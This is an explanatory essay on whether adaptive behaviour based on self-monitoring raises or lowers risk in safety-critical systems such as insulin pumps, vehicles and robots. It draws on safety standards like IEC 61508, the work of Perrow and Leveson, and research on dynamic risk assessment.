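# Does adaptive behaviour based on self-monitoring raise or lower risk in safety-critical systems?

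## Self-monitoring, adaptive behaviour and risk: the basic ideas

An insulin pump is a small computerised device that delivers insulin into the fatty tissue under the skin of a person with diabetes. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, while too little over some hours makes the blood dangerously acidic. Suppose one pump follows fixed rules, delivering the doses a doctor has set for as long as it has power and insulin. A second pump has the same rules and hardware, plus software that checks the sensor readings and the pump's own behaviour for abnormal patterns and responds when it finds one. Which pump is safer?

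Bellman, Landauer and colleagues suggested the second pump in *Self-aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). It is an example of a wide class of machines that measure and assess their own state, performance and surroundings during operation (self-monitoring) and change their own actions, settings, structure or rules as a result (adaptive behaviour). Other examples are an aircraft that retunes its controls after damage and a car that pulls over after a fault. The pump's extra layer might catch a problem that nobody listed at the design stage, but it also adds software to a kind of device in which software already causes problems. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists software error messages, alarm failure and the delivery of too much or too little fluid among the problems that users and manufacturers report most often.

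### Safety and risk

A system is safety-critical if its misbehaviour can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, take their definitions of accident and hazard from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. An accident is an unplanned event that ends in a loss. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the conditions around it are bad enough. In their water heater example, the hazard is outflowing water hotter than 90 °C for more than two seconds, which will scald somebody who has a hand under the tap. For the pump, one hazard is the delivery of more insulin than the body needs, which leads to an accident if the wearer is asleep and nobody notices. Because accidents depend on these surrounding conditions, safety is a property of the whole system in its setting, whereas a single part,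 such as the pump motor, can be reliable on its own.

The operating envelope is the set of conditions for which engineers designed and tested the system. For a portable pump, the FDA asks the maker to describe how the design copes with conditions such as water, altitude and electromagnetic interference. Conditions can move outside the envelope while the machine stays the same. Diemert and Weber imagine a parcel robot that recognises the edges of pavements. If the city paints some of those edges bright red, the robot may no longer find them.

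A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. The water heater has an easy one, with the valve shut and the power off. The parcel robot does too. As Diemert and Weber remark, it is safest if it never leaves the garage, though it is useless there. The pump has no lasting safe state. While it is off, it cannot deliver an overdose, but its wearer will soon need insulin again. Bellman and colleagues point to the same difficulty with pacemakers.

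Before a regulator or customer accepts such a system, its maker may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Makers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and test results or analyses at the bottom. The FDA recommends a safety case for infusion pumps, including insulin pumps, and the car industry's standard ISO 26262 requires one. Traditionally, the maker finishes the argument before the product goes into use, which works well if the product doesn't change afterwards.

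Risk combines the likelihood of each harm with its severity. If harm number 1 occurs p₁ times a year on average and has severity s₁, and so on for the others, then

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Which of the two pumps is safer depends partly on how much harm the monitoring layer does when it reacts needlessly. In an example with invented numbers, the fixed-rule pump delivers a dangerous overdose once in 10,000 years of use, and an overdose scores 1,000 on a severity scale, so the risk is 0.1 a year. A monitoring layer that prevents nine in ten overdoses cuts this to 0.01, but it also reacts needlessly twice a year. If each needless reaction is a beep in the night with a severity of 0.01, the total risk is 0.03, and the monitored pump is safer. If the layer instead stops the insulin each time, and a needless stop has a severity of 0.1, the total is 0.21, about twice the risk of the fixed-rule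 pump.

### The feedback loop

The usual description of an adaptive system comes from the management of computer centres rather than from medicine or aviation. In 2001 IBM warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair by hand. It proposed systems that would manage themselves, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), set out a design in which an ordinary component has a manager attached. The manager monitors the component and its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it, using shared knowledge at each step. Engineers call this MAPE-K, after the initials. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still uses the scheme to sort proposals for adding large language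 models to such systems, for instance to interpret logs or draft plans.

In the second insulin pump, one pass through the loop might go like this:

- **Monitor.** The software collects the glucose readings, the motor's record of recent doses and the battery level.
- **Analyse.** It compares these with what should have happened. Two hours after a dose of this size the wearer's glucose should be falling, and it is still climbing.
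- **Plan.** It weighs the options open to it. A further dose would be a poor choice, because the likely cause is a blocked tube. It selects an alarm and a pause in automatic corrections.
- **Execute.** It sounds the alarm and blocks the corrections.
- **Knowledge.** The dosing history, a model of how this wearer responds to insulin and a list of permitted actions sit in a common store, which every step can read and update.

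*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a drone that follows the same pattern. Its software detects that the battery is running low, plans an end to the mission and lands the aircraft.

The design splits the machine into a managed part and a managing part. The managed part does the work, such as delivering insulin or heating water, and the managing part adjusts it. Diemert and Weber argue that only the managed part acts on the outside world, so every hazard appears at the boundary between that part and the world, even if a bad choice in the managing part caused it. Engineers can therefore search for hazards in one place, although they still have to trace the causes through both parts.

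Some machines separate the manager from the rest of the system more fully than others. Kephart and Chess expected that the split might eventually become merely conceptual. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) describes a small robot vehicle that runs all four steps inside its normal control cycle, because a separate manager would be too slow on such cheap hardware. The vehicle therefore lacks the modularity of a separate manager, which lets engineers develop and verify the adaptation logic independently of the rest of the system.

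The purpose of the loop need not be safety. Diemert and Weber's water heater adapts to reach a new temperature within sixty seconds, and their parcel robot might adapt to complete two deliveries an hour. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, counts safety risks among the possible side effects of an adaptation, alongside its cost, and warns that small losses on other goals can accumulate over many adaptations. Adaptivity is also different from autonomy. A robot that crosses a city alone with a single fixed configuration is autonomous but not adaptive. A thermostat that adjusts itself to a house is adaptive, though it has very little autonomy.

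### Self-awareness in the engineering sense

Much of this literature uses the term "self-aware" for systems that build and use knowledge of their own state, behaviour and goals. Donyanavard, Rahmani and colleagues (2020), who work on processor chips, also include knowledge of the system's possible actions and their likely results in *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems through Computational Self-Awareness*. The important part is a self-model, a representation of itself that the system can use to make predictions. A plain controller measures a chip's power use, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. A controller with a self-model can first estimate what each available setting would do. An alarm in the insulin pump that sounds below a certain glucose level needs no self-model. The pump has a modest one if it calculates how much insulin should be left in its reservoir and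 detects any difference from the actual amount.

Definitions of a self-aware system differ in how much they require. The 2015 Dagstuhl research seminar *Model-driven Algorithms and Architectures for Self-Aware Computing Systems* began with a strict definition, under which a system had to know its own architecture and goals, predict the effects of changes, including its own adaptations, and adapt before the need arose. The participants ended with a broader definition, under which a self-aware system continually learns models of itself and its environment and reasons with them to act in accordance with higher-level goals. Reports and explanations count as actions under the broader definition, so a system that only informs people can qualify.

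The term "self-awareness" came from psychology. Lewis (2017), in *Self-aware Computing Systems*, starts from Alain Morin's definition of human self-awareness as the capacity to become the object of one's own attention, and from Ulric Neisser's levels, which run from basic awareness of stimuli to awareness of one's own thoughts. Lewis and colleagues turned these levels into a set of capabilities that a designer can include or leave out. Lewis notes that a minimal set is appropriate for some machines, and the pump's monitoring layer is close to the minimum.

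Self-monitoring and adaptive behaviour do not imply consciousness. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, define awareness in artificial systems as the ability to process, store and use information in the service of goal-directed action. They chose the term so that engineers could compare machines without first settling whether any of them has experiences. The precedent comes from aviation, where specialists use "situation awareness" to describe how a flight crew maintains a shared understanding of the flight, and nobody takes this to mean that the crew has a mind of its own.

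### Four degrees of adaptation

Adaptive behaviour ranges from sounding a beep to rewriting the machine's own rules, and people who argue about its safety misunderstand each other when they have different degrees of it in mind. Distinguishing four degrees is enough to avoid this confusion. The pump used to illustrate each one is hypothetical.

The mildest response is to **alert a person**. In the version Bellman and colleagues sketch, an insulin pump detects an unusual pattern, sounds an alarm and goes on dosing as before. The alarm helps only if somebody hears it and knows what to do.

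Next, the system can **switch to a fallback**, a simpler or more cautious behaviour that its designers fixed in advance. The pump suspends delivery for a limited time, or drops to a low steady rate. Bellman and colleagues suggest a similar defence against hackers, in which a device that receives an abnormal series of commands could go into a safe mode and report the event.

A system that can **reconfigure** keeps doing its full job with different settings or different parts. The pump might switch to a second glucose sensor, or from its ordinary dosing profile to one for exercise. Designers can check the options in advance, even when there are many. In one version of Diemert and Weber's water heater, the managing part chooses among ten controller settings, all of which the designers checked against the 90 °C limit before installation. Donyanavard and colleagues use the same idea on a chip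 whose power draw rises unevenly with its clock speed. They divide the speeds into four ranges and store a separate group of settings for each. In their tests, a controller for part of the speed range took 40 milliseconds on average to settle at a new power target, compared with 100 for a controller covering the full range.

The last degree is to **learn new parameters or rules in operation**, which is called runtime learning. The pump revises its estimate of the wearer's sensitivity to insulin from the past few weeks of data and uses it to calculate later doses. Diemert and Weber's corresponding example is a heater controlled by a neural network that the managing part can alter during use. There are too many possible networks to list, so nobody can test each one in advance. Donyanavard and colleagues note that changing a controller at run time invalidates its designers' formal guarantees.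 Mistakes also last longer with runtime learning. A pump that suspends delivery by mistake can resume an hour later, but a pump with a wrong estimate of sensitivity keeps giving wrong doses until the estimate is corrected.

Designers can set bounds on any of the four. Bounded adaptation stays within limits that the adapting part cannot change. For example, a pump may learn from its wearer but can never dose outside the range the doctor prescribed.

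Kephart and Chess expected software in computer centres to progress similarly. It would first gather information for administrators, then advise them, and then begin to act on lower-level decisions as the technology improved and people trusted it more. Real machines often combine several degrees of autonomy, raising an alarm for one kind of trouble and switching to a fallback for another.

### Two ways for a monitor to be wrong

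All four degrees rely on a monitor, the part that checks whether something is wrong and triggers a response if so. It can be wrong in two ways. In a missed failure (Type 1), something is dangerously wrong and the monitor does not react. For example, the pump's tube is blocked, but the monitor checks only the motor, which is turning normally. In an unneeded intervention (Type 2), the monitor triggers a response when none is needed. For example, a sleeping wearer rolls onto the glucose sensor, the pressure causes a false low reading, and the pump suspends insulin the wearer needs.

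With a given sensor, designers can usually reduce missed faults only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. An alarm that sounds at the slightest irregularity will miss few faults but wake people constantly. The right balance depends on how serious the consequences of each error are, and engineers can combine the rates and consequences of both errors into a single formula for the risk of a monitored system. Some faults go undetected at any threshold. If the dosing software and the monitor both rely on the same glucose sensor, a faulty sensor can cause a wrong dose and keep the monitor from detecting it. This is called a shared-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats both the working part and its monitor.

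### Three views

People disagree about how adaptive behaviour based on self-monitoring affects risk. One view is that it adds risk because it makes a system harder to predict and verify. Another, which Bellman and colleagues defended in 2020, is that it can lower risk when conditions arise that the designers did not foresee. A third view is that the effect depends on the limits designers place on the adaptation.

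## The view that adaptive behaviour adds risk

Engineers who hold this view usually accept self-monitoring, but they object when a machine changes its own behaviour and the people who approved it no longer know exactly what it will do. They give four reasons, some about what can go wrong and some about what anyone can know beforehand.

### Knowing in advance what the system will do

An assessor who accepts a safety case accepts a prediction of how the system will behave in the situations it may meet. According to the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British professional body for engineers, safety arguments traditionally rely on proof that the system works deterministically and operates safely across all its functions. A deterministic system always produces the same output from the same inputs and internal state.

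An adaptive system can also be deterministic, but its internal state then includes everything it has learned. The dose from a fixed-rule insulin pump depends on a few settings and the current readings, while the dose from a pump that learns also depends on the past few weeks of meals, exercise and sensor errors. Assessors do not have that history when they decide whether to approve the pump.

The people around a machine also need to be able to predict its behaviour. In *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) explains that a safety system must perform as specified every time, because unexpected behaviour can confuse people and make a dangerous situation worse.

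A little arithmetic shows how fast the work of prediction grows. Suppose a machine has ten adaptations, each of which can be on or off independently of the others: a backup sensor, a night profile, a reduced motor speed and so on. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. Testing each one is tedious but possible. The machine also has to get from one configuration to another, however, and a switch can go wrong even if both ends are safe, for instance because a valve is still half open when the new settings take effect. The direction matters too, so the number of possible switches is

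1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552.

At one minute each, the tests would take two years running continuously, and would cover only a single set of outside conditions. An eleventh adaptation would quadruple the number of switches.

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for assessing software against the main international safety standard, requires test cases for every identified mode of operation and for the transitions between modes. The modes it lists include teaching and learning, and reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions.

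Still, a million switches is the worst case. If the designers allow only one adaptation to change at a time, there are 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 switches, which would take about a week at the same pace. The water heater with ten approved controller settings has only 90 possible switches. The burden comes mostly from letting adaptations combine freely, which designers can choose not to allow.

### Faults in the added parts

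The managing part of an adaptive system consists of software, sensors and models, any of which can be faulty even when the original machine works correctly. *Architecting Self-Adaptive Critical Systems* (Giese, 2009) lists the conditions that must hold when a system adapts using models that it updates as it runs. The change itself must be consistent and on time. The models of the software and its surroundings must both be consistent and up to date, and the model of the surroundings must also be accurate enough. The reference that defines correct behaviour must be correct and complete, and the planned adaptation must deliver the guarantees that the system needs.

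The less often a machine fails without a monitoring layer, the fewer failures the layer can prevent, and the fewer it can cause before it raises the overall risk. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the layer prevents nine of the ten overdoses that the fixed-rule pump would deliver in 100,000 years. If faults in the layer's own software cause ten overdoses in that time, the wearer would be safer without it.

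The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known general version of this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that when a system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, some accidents are "normal", meaning that they follow from how the system is built and will happen sooner or later. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another quickly, with little slack in which to stop and recover. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because they are also parts that can interact. One of Perrow's cases is the Enrico Fermi reactor near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in 1966 after a piece of metal installed as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

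Adaptation can add to both properties. If the glucose sensor of a learning pump begins to drift upwards, the dosing software responds to the high readings with more insulin. The readings then fall less than expected, so the learning software calculates that the wearer has become less sensitive to insulin and raises later doses too. The small sensor fault has now changed the pump's long-term settings, and replacing the sensor will not correct them.

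In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson argues that many modern accidents involve no broken part. Each component meets its specification, but the combination is dangerous. Software makes this more likely because it lets designers build systems with more interactions than they can think through. Leveson also emphasises that whoever controls a process, human or machine, works from a model of it, and that accidents follow when that model does not match the process. Each time a machine changes its own behaviour, the operator's model of it is out of date until somebody or something updates that model.

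Perrow and Leveson disagree about how much engineers can do about complexity. In a 2009 paper, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson and colleagues objected that Perrow treated redundancy, meaning spare parts and backup devices, as the engineer's only remedy. They argued that designers can also remove interactions and loosen the coupling. If they are right, complexity is a reason to be suspicious of a particular adaptive design, but the designer may be able to address the problem. On Perrow's view, the designer has much less scope to do so.

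### When the adaptation is the cause

A fault in a monitoring layer may stay harmless for years if the layer only reports. Once the layer can act, a wrong decision can cause an accident in a machine that was working properly.

Leveson uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as an example. The American spacecraft was meant to shut down its descent engines when sensors in its legs detected the ground. The legs unfolded during the descent, and the movement produced brief false signals, which engineers knew could happen. In the most probable reconstruction, the software treated these signals as a touchdown and cut the engines about 40 metres above the ground. An unneeded intervention (Type 2) destroyed the lander even though no part had failed. This was among the simplest forms of adaptive behaviour, a single switch from one fixed mode to another. More elaborate adaptation has also contributed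 to a fatal crash, that of the X-15-3 rocket plane in 1967.

Adaptations that are each correct can produce a bad result together. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) is a survey of people who build and run software. One respondent had seen sequences of acceptable automatic actions lead to "outages worse than the root cause". Another mentioned oscillation, in which a system keeps adjusting and never settles. In both cases, a reviewer who checked each action separately could find nothing wrong.

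The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, with identical text, describes a further weakness of runtime learning. A model that keeps learning during use trains mostly on common situations, which can improve its fit to them but make it less accurate in rare ones. For example, a pump might adapt to its wearer's ordinary days for a year and become worse at handling a night when the wearer has a stomach infection and cannot keep food down. Its average performance would still improve, but for a safety function, its performance on that night may matter more.

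### Test results that go out of date

Even if thorough testing finds an adaptive system safe, the results describe the system only as it was when it was tested. According to the technical report, when an AI keeps improving its model in use, the checks meant to demonstrate its safety lose their value as its behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested.

Safety engineering has an established but slow way of dealing with change. A 1997 draft of the software part of IEC 61508, by the International Electrotechnical Commission, highly recommends analysing the impact of any modification and rechecking the altered module, at every level of stringency (IEC, 1997). At the two highest levels, it also highly recommends revalidating the complete system. The draft was written for engineers who modify a program every few months or years. A pump that revises its dosing rule every night would need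 the same steps after each revision.

The objection is therefore much stronger against runtime learning than against the milder degrees of adaptation. A pump that switches to a low, steady rate of insulin stays within the behaviour its maker tested, because the tests covered both the low rate and the switch. When a pump changes a rule by learning, the earlier test results no longer apply unless the tests covered every rule it could learn.

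### What IEC 61508 requires

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical and electronic systems working correctly. Other standards build on it, such as the one for chemical and oil plants, although aircraft and medical device regulators also have their own rules. The current edition of its software part is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010).

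The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, based on how much each function has to reduce risk. For a function that acts only rarely, SIL 1 means it fails less than one time in ten, and SIL 4 means less than one time in 10,000. Higher levels have stricter requirements for design and testing.

Among the properties that the 2010 edition sets as goals for software design, Lundteigen picks out four that AI makes hard to achieve:

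- **A correct specification.** The training data specify a learned function only implicitly, so there is no full written statement to compare it with.
- **Freedom from design faults.** Reviewers cannot read through a trained system line by line as they can with ordinary code.
- **Simplicity.** The function should be simple enough for engineers to understand and verify completely.
- **Predictable behaviour.** A system may perform worse over time, or respond strangely to a case that was missing from its data.

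On the last point Lundteigen also grants something to the other side, noting that training may prepare a system for more situations than its designers first considered. The properties themselves stand in an annex that gives guidance. A separate annex, which is binding, rates individual techniques, and here the standard deals with adaptation by name. The 1997 draft contains these four ratings:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
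|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection and diagnosis | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Graceful degradation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| AI-based fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

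Graceful degradation means dropping less important functions so that the essential ones can continue. Dynamic reconfiguration means moving the software's functions onto whatever hardware still works after a failure. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the 2010 edition gives AI the same ratings, neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at higher levels.

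The standard's definition of "not recommended" allows a developer to use a technique with that rating after explaining the reasons during safety planning and agreeing them with the assessor. Lundteigen, however, writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. Analog Devices points to a sentence in part 7, the standard's overview of techniques, that describes AI as an efficient support for supervisory actions in a system with diverse channels.

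In the upper half of the table, the standard strongly favours systems that detect their own faults and fall back to a reduced service, at the same levels where it discourages systems from rearranging themselves. The 61508 Association's guide goes further and requires self-monitoring at all four levels, with appropriate action when it detects a failure. The standard therefore supports keeping a safety-critical system's response to its own state simple and fixed in advance, but it does not support the broader claim that such a system should never change its behaviour in response to that state.

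IEC registered the final text of the third edition's software part for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and voting closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new edition sorts AI into classes instead of discouraging its use altogether. IEC (2026) says in its summary of part 1, which contains the general requirements, that the scope now clarifies the position of AI as a "software technology class". The classes come from TR 5469. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under the existing safety standards. Class II covers AI that needs other suitable methods as well, and these exist. Class III covers AI for which nobody has yet identified suitable methods. BSI, the British standards body, gives the draft scope of part 1 on its consultation page *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable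 electronic safety-related systems*. The draft applies the standard to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms in combination with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, but does not extend it to class III software.

Much therefore depends on TS 22440, which is unfinished. Its third part, a collection of worked examples, is still in development after its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Less seems to change for conventional software that adapts without AI. The main technical changes that IEC (2026) lists for the software part include new requirements for regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a modification, and a move to analysing software failures earlier in the design process. The list does not include dynamic reconfiguration.

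### What researchers and practitioners report

People who work on adaptive systems share some of these worries. In *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021) asked researchers in the field which open challenges make it difficult to handle uncertainty in safety-critical adaptive systems, such as self-driving cars. Of 51 respondents, 44 (86%) chose providing assurances that the system meets its goals, more than chose any other option.

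The figure should be read with care because respondents could tick as many options as they liked, and more than half ticked each of the others, which were scaling up, integrating machine learning and adapting before a problem arises. The question's wording also presupposed that the task was difficult. On the other hand, the respondents had good reason to think well of adaptation, yet seven of them used the comments to urge caution about it in safety-critical systems. Some warned that choosing an action in a novel situation is risky, and others that a system which learns may behave incorrectly before it has learned enough. Fifteen of the 51 held that adaptive systems can deal only with changes their designers anticipated, most often on the grounds that a system cannot monitor for something nobody thought of. The other 36 disagreed.

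The industry survey by Weyns and colleagues drew 184 valid responses from practitioners in 21 countries. Of the 100 who answered a question about risks in engineering adaptive systems, 18 met them frequently, very frequently or always, 34 sometimes, and 48 rarely or never. Their descriptions contained 66 risks:

- 20 were faults, such as incorrect functions, wrong results and bad configuration. One respondent noted that a badly chosen threshold can trigger an unwanted response.
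- 16 were difficulties in development or operation, including surroundings that vary more than expected and actions that are hard to test beforehand.
- 16 were losses in the quality of the service. Four of these concerned safety or security.
- 14 were effects on the business, such as higher costs, loss of control, and systems that fewer people fully understand.

One respondent asked who watches the watchmen. The survey answers match the four arguments well and come from experience. They are much weaker evidence of how large the risk is in a safety-critical machine, since many of the examples come from cloud computing, where the usual harm is a slow or unavailable website. The survey also didn't compare adaptive systems with fixed ones doing the same work, and people who run fixed systems could presumably list many faults too.

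### More risk, or risk that is harder to demonstrate?

This argument has a gap, because a system can be safer than its rival and still be harder to prove safe. Suppose assessors can place the fixed-rule pump's risk between 0.09 and 0.11 a year, on the scale used earlier. Their best estimate for the adaptive pump is 0.06, but they can't rule out anything from 0.01 to 0.4. Someone who wants the lowest expected harm should choose the adaptive pump, while a regulator who has to rule out the worst case will choose the fixed-rule one. Both choices are reasonable, and neither shows that the adaptive pump is more dangerous.

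The arguments from advance knowledge and from outdated tests concern how uncertain the risk is, and give no direct reason to think it lies near the top of the possible range. The arguments from added faults and wrong adaptations do concern the actual risk, but they cover only the ways adaptation can cause harm. Every safety device, even an ordinary fuse, adds parts and can act at the wrong moment. Whether adaptation raises risk overall depends on how often it causes harm compared with how often it prevents it, and the arguments don't include those rates.

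Defenders of the view have two good replies. The first is that a maker must demonstrate safety where people can die. The IET guidance recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences can be severe and there is uncertainty. This is a sound rule about who must prove what before approval, but it doesn't establish which machine would injure fewer people. The second, more fundamental reply is that testing and review remove faults as well as measure them. If a system has a million transitions and engineers can examine only a few thousand, faults in the rest will stay in the product, so being hard to verify itself adds risk.

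How widely that second reply applies depends on whether the faults can be found only by testing case by case. For some kinds of adaptation, there is another way. Giese describes work on small rail shuttles that form and dissolve convoys, so the system's structure keeps changing. The engineers wrote down the rules by which the structure can change, then analysed whether any change could lead from a safe situation to an unsafe one. If none can, the system stays safe through any sequence of changes, provided that it starts in a safe state and the model is right, so nobody has to predict which configuration the shuttles will be in at a given moment.

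Lundteigen recounts that until the 1980s engineers built the logic of industrial safety systems from electromechanical relays, and that many of them doubted software could ever replace these. Their objections, almost all of which are now also made against adaptation, were that software was less transparent and harder to verify, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that later modifications might introduce new ones. The objections were correct, and the industry developed methods to deal with them, many of which went into the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. Software then provided better fault diagnosis than relays could. The parallel is imperfect because a program that learns can change without anybody modifying it, unlike a conventional safety program.

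Evidence about a fixed system also goes out of date, as the parcel robot and the repainted kerbs showed. The fair comparison is therefore between an adaptive system and a fixed one in a changing world, and Giese requires only that the adaptive one be better. But Giese adds that an adaptive system can cover only the threats its models capture, a limit that applies to the shuttles as much as to the pump. The guarantees are therefore weakest for conditions that designers did not foresee, which are the main reason for wanting a system to adapt.

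## The view that adaptive behaviour can lower risk

A device can cause harm while every part of it works correctly. Suppose the wearer of an insulin pump loads it with insulin that has weakened on a hot windowsill. The pump passes all its self-tests and delivers the doses its rules prescribe, but the wearer's glucose climbs for hours. The view that adaptive behaviour can lower risk starts from cases like this, where the rules are sound but no longer suit the conditions.

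### Working as designed in the wrong conditions

Bellman and colleagues based their 2020 argument on two questions about a system. Engineers usually ask what would happen if it malfunctioned in conditions they had anticipated. Good design and testing can deal with that, for instance by making the device recover from an error or shut down when it enters a failure state the engineers have identified. But engineers must also ask what would happen if the system worked exactly as designed in conditions that nobody had anticipated.

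No single rule for unforeseen conditions, such as "always stop", suits every machine. A Mars rover in unfamiliar terrain may endanger itself by driving on, but stopping to wait for instructions might not save it. A pacemaker or insulin pump that switches itself off may endanger its wearer's life. If the unforeseen condition is an attacker using an unknown flaw in the software, switching off may be as dangerous as carrying on.

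On this view, authorities could certify a device only when its designers can list every operating condition and allow for each one, or they could accept that the surroundings are too complex and uncertain for such a list. In the second case, someone or something has to watch the device's state and behaviour while it runs. A remote centre could do this, but the link would add communication delays and give attackers another way in. Attackers are a realistic concern for these devices. In August 2017 the FDA announced a voluntary recall of more than 400,000 implanted heart devices because an intruder could have drained their batteries or changed their pacing. A device that monitors itself avoids both the delay and the extra way in.

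Bellman and colleagues compare the problem with constitutional law, where drafters write "normally" into a rule because they cannot foresee every case, and leave the exceptions to somebody's discretion. The pump's alarm layer does not need to exercise discretion itself, because it only has to detect that the situation may not be normal and hand it over to a person.

They write that introducing adaptive behaviour "may or may not" increase risk, and that it may reduce risk in an uncertain environment. They explicitly do not argue that insulin pumps should have even minimal self-awareness at present. They object to refusing to discuss the idea on the grounds that adaptation always adds risk. They ask whether there could be an environment in which an authority ought to refuse a pump without self-monitoring, and if so, whether that environment's features are already present. They leave the question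 open and offer no accident records or trials that would settle it.

A simple inequality shows what the answer depends on. Let *u* be the fraction of its time that a device spends in conditions its designers did not foresee. Suppose a monitoring layer adds harm *c* per year of use in foreseen conditions, through needless reactions and its own faults, and prevents harm *d* per year of use in unforeseen ones. The layer lowers the total risk if

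*u* × *d* > (1 − *u*) × *c*

With invented values of 0.01 for *c* and 4 for *d*, the layer lowers overall risk once the device spends more than about 0.25% of its time in unforeseen conditions, or 22 hours a year. The objections about added faults and wrong reactions mostly concern *c*, while Bellman and colleagues focus on *u* and *d*. Nobody can measure *u* for a new device, although incidents with similar devices give some idea of it.

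There are also more than two options. A maker who cannot list every condition can restrict who uses the device and where, build in wider margins, or investigate incidents and issue a new version. Local monitoring also has drawbacks. A remote centre that compared thousands of pumps might spot a bad batch of insulin that would look like an ordinary bad day in one pump's data. And the second option calls only for monitoring. Letting the pump change its own doses would need separate evidence that its response would be better than carrying on.

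### Measuring the present risk instead of assuming the worst

Engineers who work on robots and vehicles also argue that a fixed safety rule has to suit the worst conditions in which it will apply, because its designers cannot know which conditions will hold at a given moment. For example, a car's braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*) for speed *v* and deceleration *a*. At 50 km/h, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road needs about 12 metres to stop. If it can brake at only 2 m/s² on snow, it needs about 48. A rule that sets one distance must either require 48 metres in all weather or be unsafe in snow. In *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), an essay for the Fraunhofer network of applied research institutes, the German safety engineer Mario Trapp argues that the braking limit in an automated car's safety rules should differ between dry roads, heavy rain and snow.

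Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, describe a general scheme for adapting a machine's behaviour to risk. The machine repeatedly assesses the risk of its current situation, including its next intended action. It also assesses its own ability to stay safe, which fog or a failing part can reduce. It then adjusts its speed, distances or other safety settings to match.

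Engineers decide beforehand which features of a situation the machine will observe, how it will project them into the near future, and how it will score the result to estimate the risk. One of the group's tools uses a Bayesian network, a probability model in which evidence about one thing changes the estimate of another. Rain, poor light, the layout of the road and the behaviour of other road users all alter the estimated risk of a collision.

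A machine can assess its own abilities with simpler logic. Engineers write conditional certificates, each guaranteeing a certain level of safety if specified conditions hold. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a tractor that lets the baler behind it control its speed and steering. The two machines may come from different makers, so the baler's maker cannot know which guarantees the tractor will provide. Once a farmer connects them, the software combines the guarantees that currently hold and can set a maximum speed based on them.

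An example with invented numbers shows how the two assessments fit together. A warehouse robot may pass a worker only if the estimated chance of a collision is below 1 in 10,000. A fixed design assumes that any worker has a 1 in 10 chance of stepping into the robot's path, and that the robot then fails to stop in time once in 100 cases. The estimated chance of a collision is therefore 1 in 1,000, so the robot has to stop for everybody. A robot that measures its risk detects that a worker is walking in the same direction, which lowers the chance of a step into its path to 1 in 200. The estimate falls to 1 in 20,000, and the robot keeps moving. Later, a self-check finds that the robot's brakes have worn and would now fail to stop it in time once in 20 cases. The estimate for the same encounter rises to 1 in 4,000, so the robot slows down or stops.

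Risk can be calculated fast enough for real machines, which often have to respond within tens of milliseconds. *ReSonAte* (2021) combines the engineers' hazard analysis with the output of monitors, and its risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds on average, excluding the time the monitors need. Its estimates correlated strongly with collisions in simulation, which suggests that they can help distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones. The correlation does not show that a machine acting on the estimates would have fewer collisions.

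Supplying the inputs is harder. According to *CUBICS* (2026), monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, without giving a probability of failure, and whether the machine is in a given context, such as rain or darkness, may also be uncertain. The scores also involve human judgement. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) notes that even the international guidance on calculating risk scores for machinery includes subjective elements.

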